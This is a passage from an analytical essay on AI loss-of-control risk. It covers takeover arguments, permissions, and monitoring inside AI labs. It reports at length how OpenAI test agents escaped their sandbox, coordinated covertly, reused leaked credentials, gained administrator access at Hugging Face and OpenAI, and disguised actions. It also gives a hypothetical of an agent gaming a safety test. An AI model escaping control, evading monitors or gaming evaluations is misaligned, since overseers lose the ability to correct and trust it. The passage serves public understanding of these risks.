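Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (14 September 2026), after the attack on Hugging Face and several similar incidents. They admit to three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, as opposed to when the public uses them. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly models could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

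The first admission weakens the original argument more than it might appear to. Slow adoption doesn't protect against unreliable systems inside the company that builds them, even if it keeps the paperclip robot away from anything important elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so no customer had adopted them and no hospital or bank had had the chance to turn them down.

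The second admission weakens the claim about incentives. The 2025 essay predicted that market forces would be the main thing keeping AI under control, because poorly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense. Kapoor and Narayanan now want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how those companies govern themselves. It may still be possible to keep capability from turning into power, but that takes deliberate effort, which the companies they had counted on did not make.

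They keep much of their position, though. They believe that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, although they don't think anyone has solved the problem of controlling more capable agents. They expect additional spending on control to achieve more than additional spending on alignment. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They argue that hacking is an urgent danger because its unusual properties let agents carry it out autonomously. Other dangers, such as biological weapons and military AI, need their own defences.

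This is a useful correction to the takeover argument. An agent that excels at breaking into computers has made progress on the second and third steps but may have made none on the fourth. Even so, hacking may not be a contained problem. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that more capable agents will shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and they consider the evidence strong enough to call for urgent action.

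Above all, they still hold what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually, while it is still mild enough to correct. They see the incidents as support, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm" and bad at hiding their tracks. The public also reacted fiercely to relatively small harms.

Catching clumsy agents gives developers some warning of more skilled ones, even if only the clumsy ones get caught, as someone who accepts Bostrom's treacherous turn will argue. That warning is less useful if abilities jump, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say they did in hacking, or if companies fix the particular fault and carry on.

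The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in the 2026 incidents the agents were still trying to complete assigned tasks, people could intervene, and there was little sign that the agents had persistent goals of their own. Agents that repeatedly defeated serious attempts to control them would be stronger evidence against the view that a software failure stays a software failure. The known cases so far mostly involve weak attempts at control, so they are a poor test of what strong ones could do.

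### Were the incidents just negligence?

Kapoor and Narayanan report that most security practitioners who commented blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions and saw no new milestone in hacking. Misra likewise complained that security around the July agents was extremely lax. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that companies could reduce the flaws behind the incidents with continuous monitoring and standard controls on a *sandbox* (an isolated environment for running untrusted software). It adds that AI-assisted hackers have used traditional methods faster or more skilfully but haven't invented new ones.

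If that is right, we can learn a lot about the companies from the incidents, but little about whether AI could take over. An AI doesn't have to be unusually powerful to use access that a company carelessly left open.

A few people went further and called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes one social media user who described it as a pitch to investors. The newsletter replies that OpenAI lost control of its models, they hacked one of the company's partners, the company took days to notice, and law enforcement became involved. Such an incident would be unlikely to help sell a product to businesses that care about security.

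Negligent security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. An accounting program on a badly secured machine will run for years without looking for a way onto the internet. The danger came from combining a weak sandbox, which is an old problem, with a program that searched for weaknesses in it, which is a new one. More capable agents will presumably search better, so security that was adequate last year may not be adequate next year.

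Attributing these failures to negligence is reassuring only if there is reason to think the negligence will stop. The companies involved had more expertise in AI than anyone and a great deal to lose from embarrassment. If they were careless, a hospital or regional electricity company running agents a few years from now may be too. The strong form of the security view is that people can contain these failures, but the argument about takeover also depends on whether they actually do so.

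Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about loss of control for years, thinks the failure had already gone beyond an escape. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he says that the agents broke into Hugging Face and then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well", which he calls a loss of control over a big chunk of the company's own computing infrastructure. By his description, the agents completed part of the third step, because they expanded their access after gaining it. But OpenAI got its infrastructure back, so this would be a bounded failure in Stix and colleagues' terms, or a deviation if the damage was small.

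Software has escaped its maker's control before without having any goals of its own. *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the incidents to the Morris worm of November 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer, intending only to measure the size of the network. Because of a bug, it spread far faster than he expected and overwhelmed the machines it reached. Within hours it had infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

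The worm is evidence for both sides. It shows that a program with no intelligence can spread beyond its creator's control in an evening. But it remained a software failure, and the internet survived it without lasting harm. Because the worm could not adapt, one defence worked on every copy. An adaptive agent would be harder to stop that way.

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for a failure that a complex, tightly connected system produces in ordinary operation, even when its operators are careful. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of negligence, because a negligent company could have prevented its accident by taking reasonable care. People who call the incidents both negligent and normal need to decide how much they expect better security to achieve.

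### The dispute over "rogue"

Some critics think the vocabulary used for AI misbehaviour biases the debate from the start. In a Tech Policy Press article summarised by The Indian Express, Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that words such as "deceptive", "scheming" and "rogue" can imply intentions that an agent's behaviour doesn't establish. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides important issues. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, prefer to compare AI to the genie of folklore, which grants the wish it hears in a way the person never wanted.

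The choice of words also affects who gets the blame. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, tells The Indian Express that companies engage in "responsibility laundering" by changing how they describe their systems. After a spectacular public failure, they call the system autonomous and surprising and present themselves as its concerned stewards. After a mundane one, they call it just a tool and say an operator ignored the documentation.

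Salvaggio's warning applies most strongly to claims about the future. If an agent breaks into a database while looking for answers to a test, "it schemed to get the answers" is a loose but acceptable summary. Calling the agent "a schemer" goes further, because it implies that the agent will scheme again on other tasks and for other ends. The incident alone doesn't support that prediction, and it is easy to move from the first description to the second without noticing.

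Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, go further and argue that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. A rogue AI would have to be intelligent enough to deal with anything in the real world, yet unable to see when circumstances have made its instructions absurd. A chess engine can be that single-minded because fixed rules define everything it will ever encounter. In the open world, they think, general intelligence includes the ability to step back and question a plan. On their account, language models lack this ability. The models are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story their context has started, and what looks like rebellion shows the limits of their generality.

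This argument makes reflection part of the definition of general intelligence, so it may show that a single-minded system isn't generally intelligent, but not that such a system is incapable of hacking, earning money or deceiving people. On Archer and Suhendra's own account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without the ability to question their plan. If anything, a competent system that can't recognise an absurd instruction is close to what Bostrom and others fear. Archer and Suhendra do agree that these systems pose risks.

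Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have long disputed environmental predictions of apocalypse, takes a sensible middle position. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they don't think this settles much, because software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". Intention matters to the argument about takeover mainly because it affects whether an agent keeps going, and one that stops working once it has its score will not spend the next year defending its servers.

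### How much power does intelligence bring?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, worked through the takeover argument premise by premise in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She listed gaps that its proponents would have to fill, but did not claim to prove that a catastrophe won't happen. Two of the gaps concern how a system would gain power.

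In the takeover argument, human power comes from intelligence. Grace replies that a single clever human is not very powerful. People owe their power to knowledge that earlier generations accumulated, to tools, and to institutions that let millions of strangers work together. A machine could therefore surpass any individual without coming close to the power of humanity. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly observe that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. They add that an AI system should be compared with people who have AI systems to help them.

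Part of this advantage is easy to copy, because much of the accumulated knowledge is in writing and AI developers train their models on a great deal of it. Institutions are harder to acquire. A new AI system starts without property, a legal identity, or a workforce. Karnofsky would answer that hundreds of millions of copies could form institutions of their own. They might, but their power would then come from numbers and coordination, which a single escaped agent lacks.

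Intelligence may also bring diminishing returns. No amount of it will help anyone beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that chance or human stubbornness sets somewhat similar limits on forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either. The qualification about self-interest matters because, as they point out, participants in some persuasion experiments only had to state a belief or, at most, give up a £20 bonus to charity, which is very different from helping a machine do something dangerous.

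The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Forecasting improved greatly after researchers began to study it in the 1980s, and someone writing in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. The group compares assuming that today's best performers have reached the limit to seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. The limit could indeed be higher, but how much higher differs from one skill to another, and a takeover would require large advantages in the skills that matter over opponents who are trying to resist.

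The other gap is that the argument may prove too much. Grace applies it to corporations. They pursue goals, they can do things no individual can, and profit is not the same as human welfare. By the same logic, they should be on course to destroy everything people value. They do cause serious harm, but few people consider them a threat to human existence. Grace says that if there are reasons why corporations don't destroy the world, anyone who makes the argument about AI has to state those reasons and show that they don't apply there.

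Corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. Corporations are also slow, and their departments work at cross purposes. An organisation made of AI copies might have none of these weaknesses. I think this is a good answer for the world of Karnofsky's headcount, but a poor one for the early steps. An agent that needs people to host it, sign its contracts and repair its hardware faces many of the same restraints as a company.

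Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers technology, raised this problem of dependence in a 2014 Vox article, *Will artificial intelligence destroy humanity?* Computers rely on power stations, mines, lorries and repair crews, and therefore on an economy full of specialised machines that people operate. A system that killed those people would soon stop working. Lee also argued that power depends more on relationships than on intelligence. Presidents and generals are seldom the cleverest people in their countries. They have power because others trust them enough to do what they say. A brilliant program on a server would start without resources or trust.

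The story of Sable is partly an attempt to answer this. Lee's point still limits the timing, because no AI system could do without humanity until machines could run the whole supply chain. It is a weaker argument against a takeover in which people keep working, much as Cortés ruled the Aztecs without replacing them.

### Flawed systems and long plans

Even a system with the right opportunities would have to carry out a long and difficult plan. In *The bullseye framework* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger titotal bases a case against AI doom on this difficulty. Titotal argues that only a system with a rare combination of abilities and motives could succeed in a takeover, and that nearly all real AI systems would fail because they are flawed and uneven.

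The longer a plan is, the more chances an agent has to make a fatal mistake. If the chance is 1 per cent at each step, the agent will complete a 100-step plan about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. A system could therefore do an afternoon's work well and still almost always fail at a plan that takes months.

But the result depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine in ten, the chance of a mistake that ruins the plan falls to 0.1 per cent per step, and it completes the 1,000-step plan about 37 per cent of the time. Developers want to improve this ability because customers will pay for agents that can work unattended, and they also want to improve planning, programming and persuasion. Training is therefore pushing AI systems towards many of the skills that a takeover needs,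 which makes titotal's target larger than it would be if they acquired their abilities by chance.

An AI system could train in the separate skills a takeover requires, but it couldn't rehearse the whole plan millions of times in the real world. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars progressed slowly because current systems learn inefficiently from experience, and that this could improve.

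Some mistakes would also be impossible to repair. An agent can rerun a failed program, but it may not get another attempt after revealing itself to its developer. This supports titotal's conclusion about takeover, especially for early systems. The argument is weaker for smaller catastrophes, because an agent could do a great deal of damage before its plan fails.

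## The case that people hand over the access

Titotal's thousand-step plan is hard partly because the system starts with nothing. If people do nine hundred of the steps for it, by giving it accounts, computers and authority over equipment, only a hundred remain. With the same 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of finishing rises from one in 23,000 to more than one in three. A system that people have put in direct charge of something dangerous could cause a disaster through a single error, without any plan.

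On this third view, the important question is how much access a system already has when it fails, not how it would gain resources. People give AI systems access because it makes the systems more useful. A system that already has access doesn't need to acquire it, and its owners may also have done much of the work of expanding it. The argument assumes that people will keep giving systems more access and will be unable or unwilling to take it back, but it doesn't assume superhuman intelligence or a drive for power.

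### Drafting a payment and sending one

Stix and colleagues build their playbook around this idea. Researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI system cause a loss of control, and how strong those abilities would have to be. They therefore argue that policymakers should start with three things outside the model that they can change today. These are the system's deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances (what its surroundings make possible) and its permissions (what people have authorised).

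For example, suppose a manufacturing company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The deployment context is one company's accounts department, and the main affordance is a connection to the company's bank. The company can permit the agent to send payments itself or only to draft them for a clerk to approve.

Suppose a company's AI agent misreads a £9,000 payment as £90,000. If the agent can only draft payments, a clerk has a chance to notice the extra zero, but if it can also send them, the money is gone before anyone looks. The mistake is the same in both cases, and the company's choice of permission determines how much it costs. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes deployment as the stage that binds capability to authority, and places the earliest effective defences at that stage, in the form of narrow permissions, isolated sessions and safe defaults.

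The context matters as much as the permission. If the same agent, still allowed to send, worked at a bank that settles payments for other banks, one wrong transfer could leave several institutions short of cash they were expecting that afternoon. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would have severe effects, and if complexity and lack of time make it likely to set off further failures. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the armed forces, and AI research. They also consider what the system is used for. They would count a military AI system that helps to select targets as high-stakes, but not one that transliterates old documents in an archive. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

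For everything else, they recommend giving a system only the affordances its task requires, then limiting what it may do with them. The manufacturer could restrict the agent to approved suppliers and £500 per payment. It would also need a daily limit, because an agent that sends a thousand payments a day could lose half a million pounds without breaking the £500 rule.

A limit on what an agent may do also has to be enforced. OpenAI had trained its Operator agent to ask for consent before buying anything, but Operator once made a purchase without asking when its user wanted only a price. An instruction not to send payments can fail in the same way, whereas bank credentials that can't release money will prevent payments even if the agent ignores its instructions.

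Permissions can also widen without anyone deciding that they should. A clerk who finds four hundred correct drafts in the queue every morning will probably start approving them in bulk, and after that the agent is effectively sending the payments itself. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a study by Anthropic researchers, found a similar pattern among users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Roughly 20 per cent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, and the share rose as users gained experience. This may be sensible, since experienced users know which tasks the agent does well, but the permissions an agent has in practice can still come to differ from the ones the organisation assessed for risk.

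Stix and colleagues expect their framework to weaken over time. Every restriction makes a system less useful, so as systems improve, companies and governments will have more reason to lift restrictions. More advanced systems might also persuade people to give them more access.

### Agents inside AI companies

Stix and colleagues count AI research as high-stakes because companies and governments have strong incentives to use AI systems for it, and because AI that speeds up AI research might set off explosive growth in capabilities. Agents that do this work may also have access to what a takeover would require, such as compute and the code that trains the next model. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. By mid-2026 its model Claude was writing about 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic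 says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic published more detailed figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The only level above that is full autonomy, and Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the company's statement that Claude is "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of the work.

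These agents already work in a data centre, so they don't have to steal access to one. They don't control it, though, because the company chooses their tasks and can stop them. Having thirty thousand agents at work on separate jobs also doesn't mean that they are conspiring. METR has studied whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, which would mean keeping machines running without the company's knowledge.

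But an agent there could do lasting damage without starting one. Suppose an engineer asks it to speed up a slow test of whether a new model deceives its users. The agent drops the slowest cases, which happen to be the ones the new model would have failed. This is ordinary reward hacking, and the agent gains nothing by it, but it is much more serious here because the company uses the test to decide what to release. The company now trusts a model it shouldn't, and will go on trusting that model after the agent's session has ended.

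Anthropic's main protection is monitoring. Raj reports that every action by these agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. To find out which, the company would have to plant actions it knew to be harmful and count how many got through. The 50 cases that people see are about one in two thousand of the flagged transcripts, so human oversight of the agents depends almost entirely on software choosing the right ones.

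Outsiders can check little of this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. METR had inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He defends the redactions, saying that the details would help others go faster. That may well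 be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on a summary.

The work that people still do is also the work that companies have most reason to automate next. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an instance of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process makes the next slowest part the limit. If a change takes three days to write and one day to review, agents that write it ten times as fast cut the total from 4 days to 1.3, and review then takes up 77 per cent of the time. Even if writing were instant, the job would still take one day. A company that wants to go even faster has to shorten or automate the review, which is where a person would have caught a fault.

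### Many copies with the same fault

The invoice agent could embarrass one manufacturer, but if a thousand companies use the same model for their payments, they may all have the same problem on the same day.

Suppose a thousand companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will fail that year, and the other 990 can lend them money, staff and working software. The chance that all thousand fail is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If the fault instead lies in the model they share, and whatever triggers it reaches every company at once, the average is still ten failures a year, but all thousand companies fail together once in a hundred years on average, and none fail in the other years. A single company's record would look the same in both cases.

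The copies wouldn't need to communicate or share a goal. For example, a change in the format of bank statements could make the model read recent receipts as missing, so each agent would hold back payments until the money arrived. The suppliers' agents would then find that payments to them really were missing and hold back their own. Each agent would be acting prudently on the information it had, but the economy around them would stall. Stix and colleagues recommend looking for such cascades before deployment, including those that run through ordinary software.

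Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took the idea further in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*. In the second of its two scenarios, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as good behaviour earns it. Society comes to depend on them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack pushes many automated systems into unfamiliar conditions. Some fail, their failures disrupt others, and people can't recover from so many correlated failures. The systems don't have to agree in advance on when to rebel, because they are reacting to the same crisis.

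Shared faults can be temporary, and the organisations disrupted by the faulty security update of 2024 recovered. Copies of an AI model also differ more than copies of an update. They have different instructions, permissions and data, and their outputs vary partly at random, so a fault that ruins one company's payments might do nothing at another. A developer that finds a common fault can also repair every copy together. The danger is greatest where one copy of a model checks another's work, because both may miss the same mistake.

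### Losing control without a seizure

The slower versions of the argument don't require a failure on any particular day. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", meaning that people may be unable to say when they lost control.

Christiano's other scenario starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Police want less crime, but reported crime is easier to measure, and a company that wants satisfied customers measures what they say in surveys. Machine learning is very good at improving measurable numbers, so institutions that use it will improve theirs, and for a while life improves as well. Eventually whole institutions take part in a form of reward hacking. The easiest way to reduce reported crime may be to discourage people from reporting it, and similar distortions spread to the measurements that voters and managers use to tell whether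 things are going wrong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI systems do most of the work, a state can draw its revenue from the companies that own the systems, much as some oil-rich states depend little on taxing their citizens. People may keep the vote, but they lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to speed up losses in another, for instance when firms that have automated their work use the profits to influence the rules on automation.

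Both mechanisms would be what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In such risks, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure infrastructure and economic disruption build up and interact. A society could survive any one of them, but together they weaken it until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts these with decisive risks, in which an advanced system causes a sudden catastrophe such as an overt takeover.

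A sceptic could rightly object that much of this isn't a software failure, because every system in Kulveit and colleagues' account could do exactly what its owner asked. Their concern is political and economic, and the remedies would be political too, such as taxes, ownership rules and limits on what governments may automate. If humanity lost its influence in this way, it would be misleading to say that a misbehaving program had gained the resources for a catastrophe, and evidence of misbehaving programs is little help in estimating how likely that loss is.

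But gradual dependence can still make a software failure more harmful. When the invoice agent misreads a zero, clerks, paper records and a cautious bank can limit the loss. The same mistake is harder to stop in an economy that has automated all three. A society could come to depend on automation this much through a long series of reasonable decisions, with no misbehaviour until the end.

An economic reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people who own shares in the machines don't need wages to have power. That helps people who own a lot of shares, but it helps everyone else only if governments redistribute the gains, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would have less reason to do this.

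### Taking the access back

All of these mechanisms depend on people continuing to hand over access. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to happen slowly where the stakes are high, because organisations are constrained by regulation and the need for proven reliability. That seems a fair prediction for medicine and aviation, but it doesn't cover what AI companies do with their own models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues add that organisations may face pressure to reduce safeguards, including limits on permissions, when these are expensive or slow to develop. Slow adoption also helps people correct mistakes only if they use the extra time to look for them.

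Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic. They consider it implausible that society will avoid the state of vulnerability, where a single trigger is enough to cause a loss of control, because the economic and strategic rewards for giving AI systems access are too large. They think most paths from that state eventually lead to a loss of control, and that even solving misalignment completely would not remove the danger of ordinary malfunctions.

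This argument depends heavily on the word "eventually". With a constant 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, the chance over a century is 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty over many centuries. But if better safeguards reduce the annual chance by a twentieth every year, the total never rises much above 18 per cent. Stix and colleagues don't estimate either number, but they call for layers of monitoring, control and emergency planning to keep the danger from materialising. Those recommendations depend on people being able to influence the annual risk.

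The other hope is that institutions will withdraw access when something goes wrong. The manufacturer can cancel the invoice agent's credentials in a minute, as the engineer did with the stray key. Whether it will do so on weak evidence depends on what it would lose. Suppose that a fault, if real, would cost £10 million, and that switching the agent off for a week costs £10,000 because two clerks can take over. Switching it off is then worthwhile if there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance that the fault is real. Five years later the clerks have gone, nobody remembers how to make the payments by hand, and the same week costs £1 million. The chance of a real fault must now be at least 10 per cent to justify the cost. The managers can still switch the agent off, but they will wait longer to do it. Keeping two clerks in practice would make a shutdown less expensive, but in most years it would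 look like a waste of money.

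## The harm misbehaving software has done so far

The most expensive software failures so far involved no AI agent. They were caused by programs that could not plan or adapt but already had access to a stock exchange or to the core of the operating system on millions of computers. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test, but judging by the public evidence, they did far less damage.

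### Failures without an AI agent

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new software on seven of their eight trading servers but missed the eighth. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When customers' orders arrived, the function began to buy and sell shares, and it kept trading after the orders had been filled. It traded 397 million shares while handling 212 orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning. Engineers at first made the problem worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which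 switched on the old function there too. The trading ended when they stopped the system from sending orders. Within days, investors put in $400 million to keep the firm in business.

Nobody could stop NotPetya so simply. The American and British governments attribute this malware to Russian military intelligence, which aimed it at Ukraine. It went out on 27 June 2017 through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program. It then copied itself across the internal networks of companies that used the program and, as its creators intended, made the data on each computer unrecoverable. It spread far beyond Ukraine, and multinationals with a single office there lost systems around the world. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

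NotPetya forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Maersk recovered one essential set of network records only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the machine that held the last good copy. NotPetya had no way to replace the machines it ruined, so it stopped spreading once it had run through the networks it could reach.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike caused a comparable disruption by accident. It sent its customers' Windows computers a small file that described new kinds of attack. The file called for 21 pieces of data, but the program that read it supplied only 20, and it crashed when it tried to read the last one. The program ran in the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed with it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers,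 but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Six days later about 97 per cent were working again.

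A false warning can be more dangerous than any of these failures, even though it does no direct damage. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Its satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the glow of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he told his superiors that the alarm was false. Ground radar then showed no missiles. It is hard to say how close this came to nuclear war, because Petrov couldn't launch anything himself and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. The system could only issue warnings, so its error did no damage once Petrov had dismissed this one.

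Stix and colleagues define a bounded loss of control as starting at $1.4 billion of damage. NotPetya did about seven times that much damage, and the CrowdStrike update did about four times as much. A program therefore doesn't need intelligence to cause a very expensive disaster if people have already installed it widely. These cases are much weaker evidence about whether software can gain access for itself. Only NotPetya did so, by collecting passwords from the machines it infected, and it followed a method its developers had written in advance.

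### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone having written out the steps for them. OpenAI was using the agents to test how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and a research model trained to be highly persistent, which the company did not plan to release. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its products use to block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so many may have been impossible.

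The trouble began on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in training left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. The sandbox let agents fetch software packages from this service. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May, some agents were using a flaw in the service to reach the internet. A month later, agents in a hacking test made themselves administrators of the service, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI took it offline the next day, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the holes it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

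On 8 July agents reached the internet again and found a new way to leave one another messages, and the next day one got past the network controls through another flaw. The behaviour had returned by a different route after a repair, which an ordinary bug cannot do. However, no agent had to keep running through the repair, because OpenAI started new runs. It had also trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board was in use.

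The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day agents began running their own commands on one of the company's working machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. In total they ran code on 41 machines that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. On 13 July they altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached a product.

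METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents organised themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. Some of the agents under it worked as recruiters, persuading agents with little working time left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. METR concluded that the group was mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

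The known damage to outsiders was small for so much activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents had attacked it, describes no tampering with public models, datasets or applications. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the loss for customers was limited to five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests and some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and report the break-in to law enforcement. It did not say how much this work cost.

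The harm was small partly because of the agents' goals. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker with the same administrator-level access to several groups of machines could have deliberately interrupted a service that AI developers all over the world use. This case is therefore poor evidence that agents with this much access can do only small damage.

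Agents also got deep into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left in the package service. They used the keys to become administrators again, then took control of a group of OpenAI's cloud machines. They may also have exposed a limited part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. They could keep this access without hiding a program anywhere, because they could issue themselves new credentials whenever they needed them. These events fit Russell's description of agents that came back and took control of part of OpenAI, except that these were different agents from the ones that had left. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

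The attack on Hugging Face died down because many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July. By that morning, every central coordinator that METR had identified was gone. METR doesn't know why so many runs stopped at once. The 41 machines had carried out the agents' commands, but the models were still running inside OpenAI's test, so an agent couldn't use the access it had gained once its run ended. Hugging Face cut off what remained on 13 July. A week later, after an alert about its own network, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that had carried the agents' messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. The clean-up and the halted research may well have cost more than the damage to Hugging Face.

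Much of this history depends on OpenAI's account of its own failure. A three-person team from METR spent six days at OpenAI and read records of about 1,300 agents, but its brief did not cover the extent of the break-in. The team also had to leave much of the sorting to AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. About 7 per cent of the records contained actions that agents had disguised, although every disguise METR found was a small test. Hugging Face's evidence independently supports the main facts. OpenAI found that its agents' files contained credentials Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack, and both companies traced the activity to the same outside account. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions and estimated that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, according to its own reconstruction, quoted in skybrian's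 *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

### Break-ins during other companies' tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. The models were told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. They were also told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

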